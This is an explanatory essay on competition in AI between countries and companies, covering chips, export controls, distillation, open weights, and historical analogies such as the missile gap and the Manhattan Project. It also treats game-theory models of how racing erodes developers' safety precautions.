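# AI Competition Between Nations and Companies, and the Fear of Falling Behind

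## Who is competing, and for what

Companies and governments are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, secure the computers it runs on, and put it to use. They want AI power, meaning the ability to build, run and use advanced AI for economic, military or political advantage. The contest took its present shape in late 2022. In October, the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in November the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed the public and many investors what the technology could do.

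No single country or company holds everything they are competing for. Competitors that look comfortably ahead often believe they are behind or soon will be, and that belief explains many of their choices. Judging whether it is reasonable in a given case requires knowing who the rivals are and what each has.

### The competitors

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most frontier models come from three American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (which makes Gemini). *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three. Other companies that build models include Meta, Amazon, the chip designer Nvidia, and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX.

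China's list is longer. Foreigners tend to know DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many smaller firms also maintain their own families of models. Some developers come from other industries. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to models. Gul concludes that China's position does not depend on any one company, since one or two could fail badly and the country would still be near the frontier. That seems right, though popularity on a marketplace reflects price as well as quality, and a country can have many good models without having the best one.

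The US and Chinese governments are also competing, but with different aims. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and the Chinese military want AI as a general-purpose technology, which the policymakers hope will improve factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). He said the policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Washington worries more about who has the strongest model. *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, a 2026 Brookings podcast, contrasts American AI, driven by private investment, with Chinese AI, driven by state planning. This contrast is a little too simple, because DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project and the Pentagon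 is a large customer of the American companies.

Most other states depend on one of these two countries, and many depend on both. Three American companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, hold around 70 per cent of the European market for cloud storage, according to the London think tank Chatham House. It also cites a March 2026 poll in which 86 per cent of Europeans thought it plausible that the US government might suddenly cut off their access to important technology. Few of these states can hope to match the leaders, so they hedge by buying from both sides, adopting cheap models they can run themselves, and keeping the systems that matter most for security under domestic control. A few have leverage of their own. Taiwan makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the best ones.

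### What they compete for

Most of the attention goes to model capability, meaning how well a model reasons, writes software, or works through a long task without help. People usually express a lead as time. A company is "six months behind" if its best model does what the leader's model did six months ago. American models lead in capability, by several months or more in Chan's estimate.

The second part of AI power is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Among companies, Google alone owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of theirs, according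 to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Anthropic rents from Google, which is also one of its two main competitors.

Skilled people are scarcer than money. In mid-2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for work at Google DeepMind, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had already gone there. The Chinese edition of Harvard Business Review discussed these moves in *国内谁最可能对标Anthropic* ("Which Chinese company could become Anthropic's counterpart?", 2026). It reports that successful founders and chief technology officers have taken jobs at Anthropic as ordinary researchers because they think it is the company closest to AGI. If so, a reputation for being ahead helps a company recruit the people who keep it ahead, and losing that reputation makes recruiting harder. China has plenty of talent, however. Chan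 notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

AI companies compete for customers because revenue buys compute, and because investors invest or lend more when revenue is growing. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from a rate of $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth as much revenue as those two.

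Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy or an army. It brings a country most of the technology's economic benefit, but it does not follow automatically from invention. The United States is the clearest example of a competitor that is ahead in one respect and behind in another. It has the strongest models and most of the chips, but Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks it 21st in the world by the share of working-age people who use AI, at 31.3 per cent. The United Arab Emirates comes first at 70.1 per cent. The ranking is a limited measure because it counts users and not how much they do, so an office worker who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Still, American officials could reach opposite conclusions about whether the country is winning, depending on whether they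 look at model scores or this ranking.

Countries are also competing to use AI in their militaries. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform that offers its three million staff chatbots from several leading American companies. Chatham House reports that China's army is using DeepSeek's models in experiments with drones that fly themselves. Armies want AI partly for mundane reasons, such as a shortage of personnel.

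### How companies make a frontier model

A company first gathers an enormous amount of text, computer code and images, much of it from the internet, and cleans it. Engineers then set up a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, or parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 model has a trillion of them, according to 哈佛商业评论.

At first the weights are random and the network produces nonsense. In the next stage, pre-training, chips run the network on passages from the data, and it predicts what comes next, one fragment of a word at a time. After each batch of predictions, a standard procedure calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of fragments, the network has absorbed a great deal about language, facts and reasoning, but it only continues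 text. In post-training, developers make it useful by showing it examples of good answers and then having it attempt tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test. The training makes the network more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts.

Once a model is on sale, every answer it gives takes further computation, which developers call inference. With hundreds of millions of users, the total is large.

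All of these stages after the first run on the same kind of chip. More computation has also reliably made AI systems more capable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that over a decade of evidence now supports the scaling laws that describe this pattern. He has an interest in investors believing it, but his competitors' budgets suggest that they believe it too. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026, most conspicuously on data centres, according to Chan. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

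Chips are a scarcer input to AI than data or ideas. Researchers publish their ideas or take them to new jobs, and anyone can collect much of the data from the internet. Chips have to be made in a factory, and a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures almost all of the advanced ones, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. An AI chip also needs stacks of very fast memory and advanced packaging, a delicate process that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of both in 2025. The computing power that chipmakers add to the world's stock doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but demand still exceeds supply.

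According to figures Epoch AI compiled for 2025, compute made up about 70 per cent of Anthropic's expenses and around 60 per cent at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Staff cost much less, despite widely reported high salaries. The Anthropic figure is based on press reports of its finances.

### Holding a lead, and catching up

Because so few firms can make the chips, a government with influence over those firms can decide who gets them. Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad or giving foreigners access to it. The American controls of October 2022 and 2023 restricted sales to China of both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and ASML cannot sell China its most advanced machines. Smugglers still get chips into China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025,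 which would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country, though the true number could be less than half that or more than double. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Chan judges that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but have also pushed China to build its own chip industry, which may weaken or end the United States' leverage later.

One way for a follower without enough chips to keep up is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and uses the answers as training examples for its own. This gives it some of the benefit of the leader's work without paying for the experiments that produced it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all accused outsiders of doing this on a large scale through networks of disguised accounts, and Anthropic named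 several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Chan takes the accusations seriously but doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress. Distillation can improve a model only so far, and Chinese developers have published real innovations that American researchers recognise, many of them ways of getting more out of fewer chips.

Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning that customers send requests to the company's computers and never see the weights. Many Chinese developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer gains users but gives up some revenue and all control over what people do with the model afterwards, because it can't recall the copies. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and programmers had made over 100,000 variants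 of Alibaba's Qwen models by the time the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published *Two Loops* (2026). The commission, which advises the US Congress, thinks that wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. Open weights also let followers everywhere, including in the United States, start from a good model instead of from nothing. Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Qwen.

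Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, could instead widen a lead. If a better model helps its makers build the next one sooner, a company a few months ahead might pull further away, and its rivals would have reason to fear even a small gap. Some of the conditions for this are present. Amodei writes that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. However, that figure measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much faster they progress. Experiments also still need scarce chips, which may limit this kind of acceleration as well.

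### Two rivalries

At least two competitions with different contestants could be called "the AI race", though people often speak as if there were only one. Strictly, a race is a competition in which being first, or not being last, seems to matter more than doing the work well.

AI companies compete mostly with rivals in their own country. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, and according to Gul, Chinese developers compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign companies. Companies want customers, staff and capital, and one that falls behind may lose all three. Governments compete over military strength, economic growth and which countries will depend on whose technology. A company can fall behind without its country doing so. If Anthropic takes OpenAI's customers, OpenAI's shareholders are worse off, but the United States is not. When an executive warns that "we" are falling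 behind, "we" may therefore mean the company or the country.

It is often unclear who is competing and for what, partly because companies have reasons to keep it unclear. Chatham House describes how Silicon Valley firms that used to present themselves as neutral and global now offer themselves to Washington as allies in its competition with China. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, says that its mission is to "defend the West". Anthropic has argued publicly for export controls on chips. Amodei presents them as one of the few useful steps that were politically possible before the dangers of AI became obvious, and he may well be right. The controls also keep chips from developers who sell cheaper substitutes for Anthropic's product. A policy can serve both the country and the company, but a company that warns legislators about a foreign rival has its own interest in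 what they decide.

Governments treat companies as national assets. China does so openly, under a doctrine of "civil–military fusion" under which private firms are expected to help modernise the army. The United States does so less formally and can act abruptly. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend public access to its most powerful models over national security concerns, and the suspension lasted more than two weeks, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The administration used export controls, this time on an American company's own models rather than on chips bound for China. The Commerce Department lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

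Around the same time, Z.ai's market value passed a trillion Hong Kong dollars, more than Baidu's or Xiaomi's. 哈佛商业评论 attributes the rise to the company's release of a strong new model and to American restrictions on Anthropic, which would make it harder for Chinese customers to use the best foreign model.

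## Why fear of falling behind differs from wanting to lead

A government that pays for AI data centres may want to dominate its rivals, or it may only want to keep them from dominating it. An observer can't tell which from the data centres alone. A government or company that fears falling behind is trying to avoid the losses it expects if a rival gets ahead. It doesn't have to want the lead itself and might be content with a tie.

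Ambition means wanting the lead itself, or what one could do with it. Greed means wanting a particular gain, such as profit or territory, and a lead is useful to the greedy only if it brings that gain. Imitation means doing something because others do it. A company that opens an AI laboratory because every company of its size has one may never have asked what it would lose without one.

### If the rival stopped

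One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what a competitor would do if it learned its rival had stopped. Suppose Anthropic's managers heard that OpenAI and Google had given up training new models. If the managers had been hurrying only because they feared being overtaken, they would slow down. If they wanted the customers, or wanted to be first to AGI, they would carry on.

An imitator would also slow down if its rival did, so it helps to ask whether the competitor would follow its rival into something harmless. If OpenAI started making furniture, an imitator would be somewhat tempted to do the same, while a frightened competitor would be relieved.

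The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compares two games that make the difference more precise. In the Stag Hunt, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes. Every hunter likes sharing the stag best and waiting while someone else runs off least, so each will stay if sure of the others and leave if in doubt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player most wants to cheat while the other cooperates, so cheating pays even when a player is sure the other will cooperate. A competitor driven only by fear is in a Stag Hunt, while an ambitious or greedy one has the preferences of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

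Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is peaceful now may not stay that way. A frightened government might therefore keep its own laboratories open after its rival stopped, unsure how long the halt would last. This makes failing to slow down weaker evidence of ambition than it seems, unless the rival's halt was believable and hard to reverse.

Governments usually have to guess in advance whether a rival is driven by fear or ambition, and they can guess wrong either way. Jervis warns that a heavily armed state may only be insecure, one "which if conciliated will reduce its arms, and if confronted will reply in kind". But he also describes how Britain in the 1930s took Hitler for a man with limited grievances and tried to satisfy them.

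### The security dilemma

Rivals can fear each other even if none of them wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz called this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no authority above them, such as states, have to worry about attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbours less safe, and the neighbours gather power in turn.

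Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet strong enough for that could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. The British often overlooked this, complaining that a strong German fleet would expose Britain to invasion while a strong British fleet would not do the same to Germany. Jervis thinks they were half right, since Germany had built its navy for use against Britain.

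People who know their own intentions are harmless tend to assume that others know it too. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO alliance. On that view, a Soviet objection to NATO was proof that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

Jervis argues that how bad the dilemma is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether other states can tell them apart. Combining these two factors gives four situations.

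| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | The most dangerous case. States that want only safety behave like aggressors. | The dilemma is milder. Peaceful states can often all be fairly safe. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may succeed. | The safest case. States can protect themselves without alarming others. |

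The type of weapon matters. For example, one side's missile submarines are poor at destroying the other's, so each side can build more without forcing the other to respond. Beliefs about weapons matter too. Trenches and machine guns favoured defence in the First World War, but European leaders before 1914 thought that attack had a large advantage, and they armed and mobilised accordingly. Jervis argues that if they had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have been in the safest of the four situations he describes.

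AI is closer to the top row of the table. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them, and a foreign observer cannot tell from looking at a data centre which use its owner intends. It is much less clear whether attack has the advantage. How long a competitor can safely wait may matter more. Jervis observes that states able to survive being cheated do not have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. If recursive self-improvement let a small lead grow into a large one, waiting would become riskier and the dilemma would be worse.

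The theory fits companies less well than states. OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to courts and police, and neither can invade the other. A company that falls behind may go bankrupt, but it doesn't face conquest as a state might.

### Having something to lose

The security dilemma can frighten even someone who weighs risks with perfect calm. Most people are less calm than that, and they are especially sensitive to losses. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed that people making risky choices judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that a loss generally weighs more than a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion.

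Suppose a company with 60 per cent of a market loses ten points to its only rival, leaving each with half. If the leader thinks of its 60 per cent as the starting point, it will mind the loss more than the rival enjoys the gain. This may partly explain why competitors who look comfortably ahead are often so anxious.

Kahneman and Tversky also found that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which may help explain why both insurance and gambling are popular. A remote chance that a rival will make a decisive breakthrough might likewise get too much attention. But their theory is about individuals, and a board of directors or a ministry has analysts and budget meetings to restrain it, though these don't always help.

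A leader that expects to be overtaken has a further reason to act. Dale Copeland, in a volume of the *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs* series (2000), argues that a militarily dominant but declining state is the most likely to start a major war. A rising state should wait because it will be stronger later, while a declining state will never have a better chance than now and cannot be sure what its rival will do with its growing power. Copeland thinks the danger is greatest when leaders see the decline as deep and inevitable. He applies the theory to Germany in both world wars and says declining powers also brought on seven major wars before 1900.

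In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Jack Levy distinguishes the preventive motive, which concerns a more distant threat, from pre-emption, which means striking because the other side is about to strike. He suggests that the preventive motive grows with how fast a state is declining, how far behind it expects to end up, and how likely it thinks a future war is.

Copeland's cases do not clearly show that fear was the motive. A state that wanted conquest would also do best to attack at the height of its power, and Copeland says that waiting makes sense for rising states whatever their goals. His theory may explain when Germany went to war but not why it wanted to. Jervis regards 1930s Germany as dissatisfied with what it had, and it is hard to believe that Hitler would have stopped if his neighbours had.

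Randall Schweller, writing before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, found that decline had only sometimes led to war, and that no democracy had ever started a preventive war against a rising challenger. Democracies made concessions, found allies or built up their own strength instead. Some supporters of the Iraq invasion defended it as preventive, though Iraq was hardly a rising challenger. In AI, countries and companies that fear falling behind ordinarily respond by building up their own strength, and sabotaging a rival's project would be an extreme response.

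### The unequal-loss rule

Fear of falling behind can also come from calculating possible losses. Suppose a company is deciding whether to invest in research that might lead to a breakthrough. If it invests and no breakthrough comes, it loses 10. If it stays out and a rival makes the breakthrough, it falls behind and loses 100. For simplicity, suppose it loses nothing if it invests and the breakthrough comes, or if it stays out and none does.

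Let *p* be the chance of a breakthrough. Investing has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − *p*), and staying out has an expected loss of 100 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1 in 11, and above that, investing is better. With a chance of 1 in 5, for example, the company expects to lose 8 by investing and 20 by staying out. So it should invest even though it thinks the investment will probably fail, much as a homeowner buys insurance against a fire that probably won't happen.

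This assumes that investing gives complete protection. If it instead halves the loss from a breakthrough, to 50, investing is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakthrough exceeds 1 in 6.

Loss aversion lowers the threshold for investing only if managers see wasting 10 differently from being left behind, which depends largely on how the choice is described to them. If they see both as losses, doubling the weight of losses doubles both sides and changes nothing. If they treat the 10 as profit they could have made, and being overtaken as a true loss that counts double, they will compare 10 with 200 and invest whenever the chance exceeds 1 in 21.

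A more serious problem is that the rule treats *p* as independent of what rivals do, when it depends on it. Suppose there are two identical companies, and a breakthrough has a 1 in 5 chance if at least one of them invests but can't happen otherwise. If both invest, neither is left behind. Investing still has an expected loss of 8, while staying out has an expected loss of 20 multiplied by the chance that the other company invests. Each company should therefore invest if it thinks that chance is more than 2 in 5. If each expects the other to invest, both will, with an expected loss of 8 each, even though neither would lose anything if both stayed out.

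Neither company has made a mistake, given what it expects of the other, because it would be foolish to stay out alone. Formal models of races examine where this reasoning leads, but even this simple example shows a problem that gets worse if the decision is repeated. A company that has matched its rival still faces a possible loss of 100 next year, so another 10 still looks worth spending. After ten rounds, each company has wasted 100 on investment, as much as the loss it was trying to avoid.

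Jervis found a real example in a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built one, and would be much worse off if Russia alone did. If both built one, they would spend a good deal of money and end up where they started. The memorandum therefore argued for building the railway. Jervis points out that it left out the possibility that neither country would build one.

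The other weak point is the assumed loss of 100 from being left behind. Nobody can look this number up, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the loss is 20, investing is worthwhile only when the chance of a breakthrough exceeds 1 in 3. If it is 1,000, a chance of 1 in 100 is enough, and if it is 10,000, so is a chance of 1 in 1,000. Someone who persuades a government that the loss would be enormous can therefore argue for investing without showing that the loss is likely.

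American officials had an argument of this kind over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Jervis quotes the supporters' reply: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two sides disagreed mainly about how much harm a Soviet lead would do, which they could not settle by testing a weapon.

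### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. Many Americans feared that the Soviets were building missiles much faster than the United States could. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles, and CIA analysts believed him.

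In February 1960, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles by mid-1961. The true number was four, according to the CIA history *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). The agencies also kept revising their forecasts for mid-1963.

| Date of forecast | CIA director or majority of agencies | Air Force |
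|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 |

When mid-1963 came, the Soviet Union had 91.

The fear was reasonable at first, because the Soviet tests were real and American spy planes had photographed only part of a very large country. But evidence against a crash programme accumulated. In August 1959 a panel of experts found that the Soviets had carried out only 15 tests since its last meeting, fewer than the 20 to 30 it had expected. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, and found no sign of them.

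The CIA's analysts were baffled, but the Air Force had concluded that the agencies were failing to find the missile sites. If it took missing evidence only as a reason to look harder, it is hard to see what could have convinced it that there was no missile gap. The Air Force also had an interest in the answer, as did the other services. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and say that they served each service's short-term interests. The Army and Navy gave the lowest figures, which were closer to the truth, but a smaller Soviet missile force also suited them.

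Satellite photographs helped to settle the matter, as did reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British. In the spring of 1961 he reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted people to believe in a force that hardly existed. By September the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers able to hit the United States (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). They still thought the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, so the Americans' allies had more reason to worry than the Americans did.

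The United States apparently did not slow down much once it knew the Soviets were behind. John Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, implies that it eventually built about a thousand of its new Minuteman missiles. This could reflect ambition, but a frightened government would also have kept building, because the Soviets had started late and had not stopped. Penkovsky warned that they would eventually have many missiles, and the September 1961 estimate judged that from about 1963 they could add 100 or more launchers a year.

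### The bomb that Germany did not build

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is a better test because the rival, Germany, really had stopped. Many of the project's scientists had joined for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the project with a British team, is a particularly clear case. In a 1985 article quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005), he wrote that he had thought the only way to prevent a German bomb from being used was for the Allies to have one and threaten to retaliate. He never imagined that the Allies should use theirs, even against Germany.

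Rotblat recalled that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because the Soviet Union was then an ally and was doing much of the fighting. Writing forty years later, he did not claim to remember Groves's exact words, but he was certain of their meaning.

By then Rotblat had begun to doubt that Germany could finish a bomb before losing the war. He stayed anyway because, as he says in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, which meant that the Allies had spent much of the war competing with a project that had already ended. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary in *Science*,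 he was the only scientist to quit on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

The project went on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The scientists tested a bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. Fear of a German bomb explains why Rotblat joined and why he left, but not why the project continued. Part of the explanation is that the United States was still at war with Japan. Groves's remark suggests that he also saw the Soviet Union as a rival, although it does not show whether he feared it or wanted to dominate it. The physicist Niels Bohr was already worried about a nuclear arms race between East and West.

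In the *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his article published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rotblat also tries to explain why his colleagues stayed. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide what to do with their work. Of those with qualms, some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some were afraid for their careers. The reason he heard most often was the scientists' curiosity about whether their calculations were right.

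## How competition changes the choice of caution

A company that fears falling behind can gain time by taking fewer precautions, for example by releasing a model after two weeks of safety tests instead of two months. If the model does serious harm, the company's customers, its rivals and people who have never heard of the company may all suffer. A race to the bottom is competition that leads each side to cut precautions because the others might.

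Game theorists and economists have built models to find out when competition makes AI developers less cautious. Some models predict a race to the bottom, some predict one only if rivals distrust each other, and others predict that companies will sometimes be too slow. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how bad an accident would be, who would suffer from it, and what competitors know about each other.

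### Three games

Suppose two companies are competing for a prize worth 10. Each can expect half if both are careful or both hurry, but a company that hurries alone takes the whole prize. Hurrying also risks a disaster that hurts both companies equally, whoever causes it. The table shows what one company can expect under three sets of assumptions about the disaster. The first two sets produce the games that Jervis compares, and the third produces the game of Chicken.

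| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a disaster to each company | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Chance of disaster if one hurries | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of disaster if both hurry | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| **Result if both are careful** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Result if only this company hurries** | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| **Result if only the rival hurries** | −2 | −6 | −3 |
| **Result if both hurry** | 2 | −4 | −7 |

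In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a company that hurries alone wins 10 but has a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, so its expected payoff is 8. Hurrying is the better choice whatever the rival does, because it yields 8 rather than 5 if the rival is cautious, and 2 rather than −2 if the rival hurries. Both companies therefore hurry and get 2 each, although they would get 5 each if both were cautious. Trust doesn't help, so the remedy is to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 4 for hurrying would make caution the better choice in every case, but someone has to detect the hurrying and collect the fine. A government can do this when the competitors are two companies on its own territory, but it is hard for anyone to do when they are two governments.

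The Stag Hunt differs only in that a disaster is three times as harmful. A company now does best to match its rival. With these numbers, it should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 2 in 3. No fine is necessary, but each company needs good evidence about what the other is doing, so the remedy is inspection and communication.

Some executives say they are in this position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei said he would prefer it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these answers to suggest that each company would slow down if its rivals did. They may be right, though an executive risks little by supporting a joint pause when nobody is offering one.

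Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. It fits AI if one company hurrying is fairly safe but two hurrying at once is very dangerous, perhaps because a single leader still has time for some checks that closely matched rivals would skip. Each company then wants to do the opposite of what the other does, but each would prefer to be the one that hurries, so each benefits from seeming unwilling to give way. A government that vows to build the most powerful AI whatever anyone else does may be trying to make its rival give way, but if both governments make that vow, they may both end up hurrying, which is the most dangerous outcome. The remedy is to agree in advance who gives way and to compensate them, for instance with a share of the winner's profits.

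A public promise to be careful has opposite effects in these last two games. In the Stag Hunt it reassures the rival, who can then safely be careful as well, whereas in Chicken it encourages the rival to hurry, since hurrying now looks safe.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield name five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the example. High trust means a company is confident that its rival will be careful. Shared upside means the result is good when both are careful, and shared downside means it is bad when both hurry. Low exposure means a company loses little if it alone is careful, and low advantage means it gains little if it alone hurries. In the Stag Hunt, reducing the loss from being careful alone from 6 to 5 lowers the confidence a company needs from 2 in 3 to 1 in 2,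 and so does worsening the result when both hurry from −4 to −5.

The risk of a worse disaster can encourage cooperation, and biological weapons may be an example. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, some people argue that states have seldom used these weapons, even though the treaty against them is weak, because they are quite likely to infect the user.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. If the states think losing control of the AI would be much less harmful than losing the race, both race, especially when they are level. If they think it would be more harmful, they are in a Stag Hunt, where each does best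 to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If they think the harm would be great enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In one unequal case, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

The simple example works in much the same way. With the risks in the first two columns of the table, hurrying is always better if a disaster means a loss of less than 50. Between 50 and 100, each company should be careful only if it is assured the other will be, and above 100 each should be careful whatever the other does. So people who argue about whether AI is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt may actually disagree about how bad and how likely a disaster is. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys and expert statements to show that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. These are some evidence of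 opinion, but they don't show that either government fears this enough to pause. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The lopsided case and the Stag Hunt also depend on caution being all or nothing. If states can choose any level of safety, they may reduce it a little at a time.

### How a lead buys caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competing AI teams may gradually reduce their caution. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so a less capable team can win by being less careful. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

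A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds the rival's success. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and could expect to get about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

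*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can set its safety level as high as Δ/*e* without tempting the follower to overtake, and it gains nothing by setting it lower. It therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1, which is the paper's result.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
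| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

In the top row, if both teams start out perfectly safe, the follower can expect 0.5 from the leader's success, but almost 0.8 if it cuts its own safety to just under 0.8 and wins. The leader then trims its safety slightly to get back in front, the follower trims a little more, and so on. They stop when the leader's safety is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2, because the follower can then expect 0.2 whether it overtakes or not.

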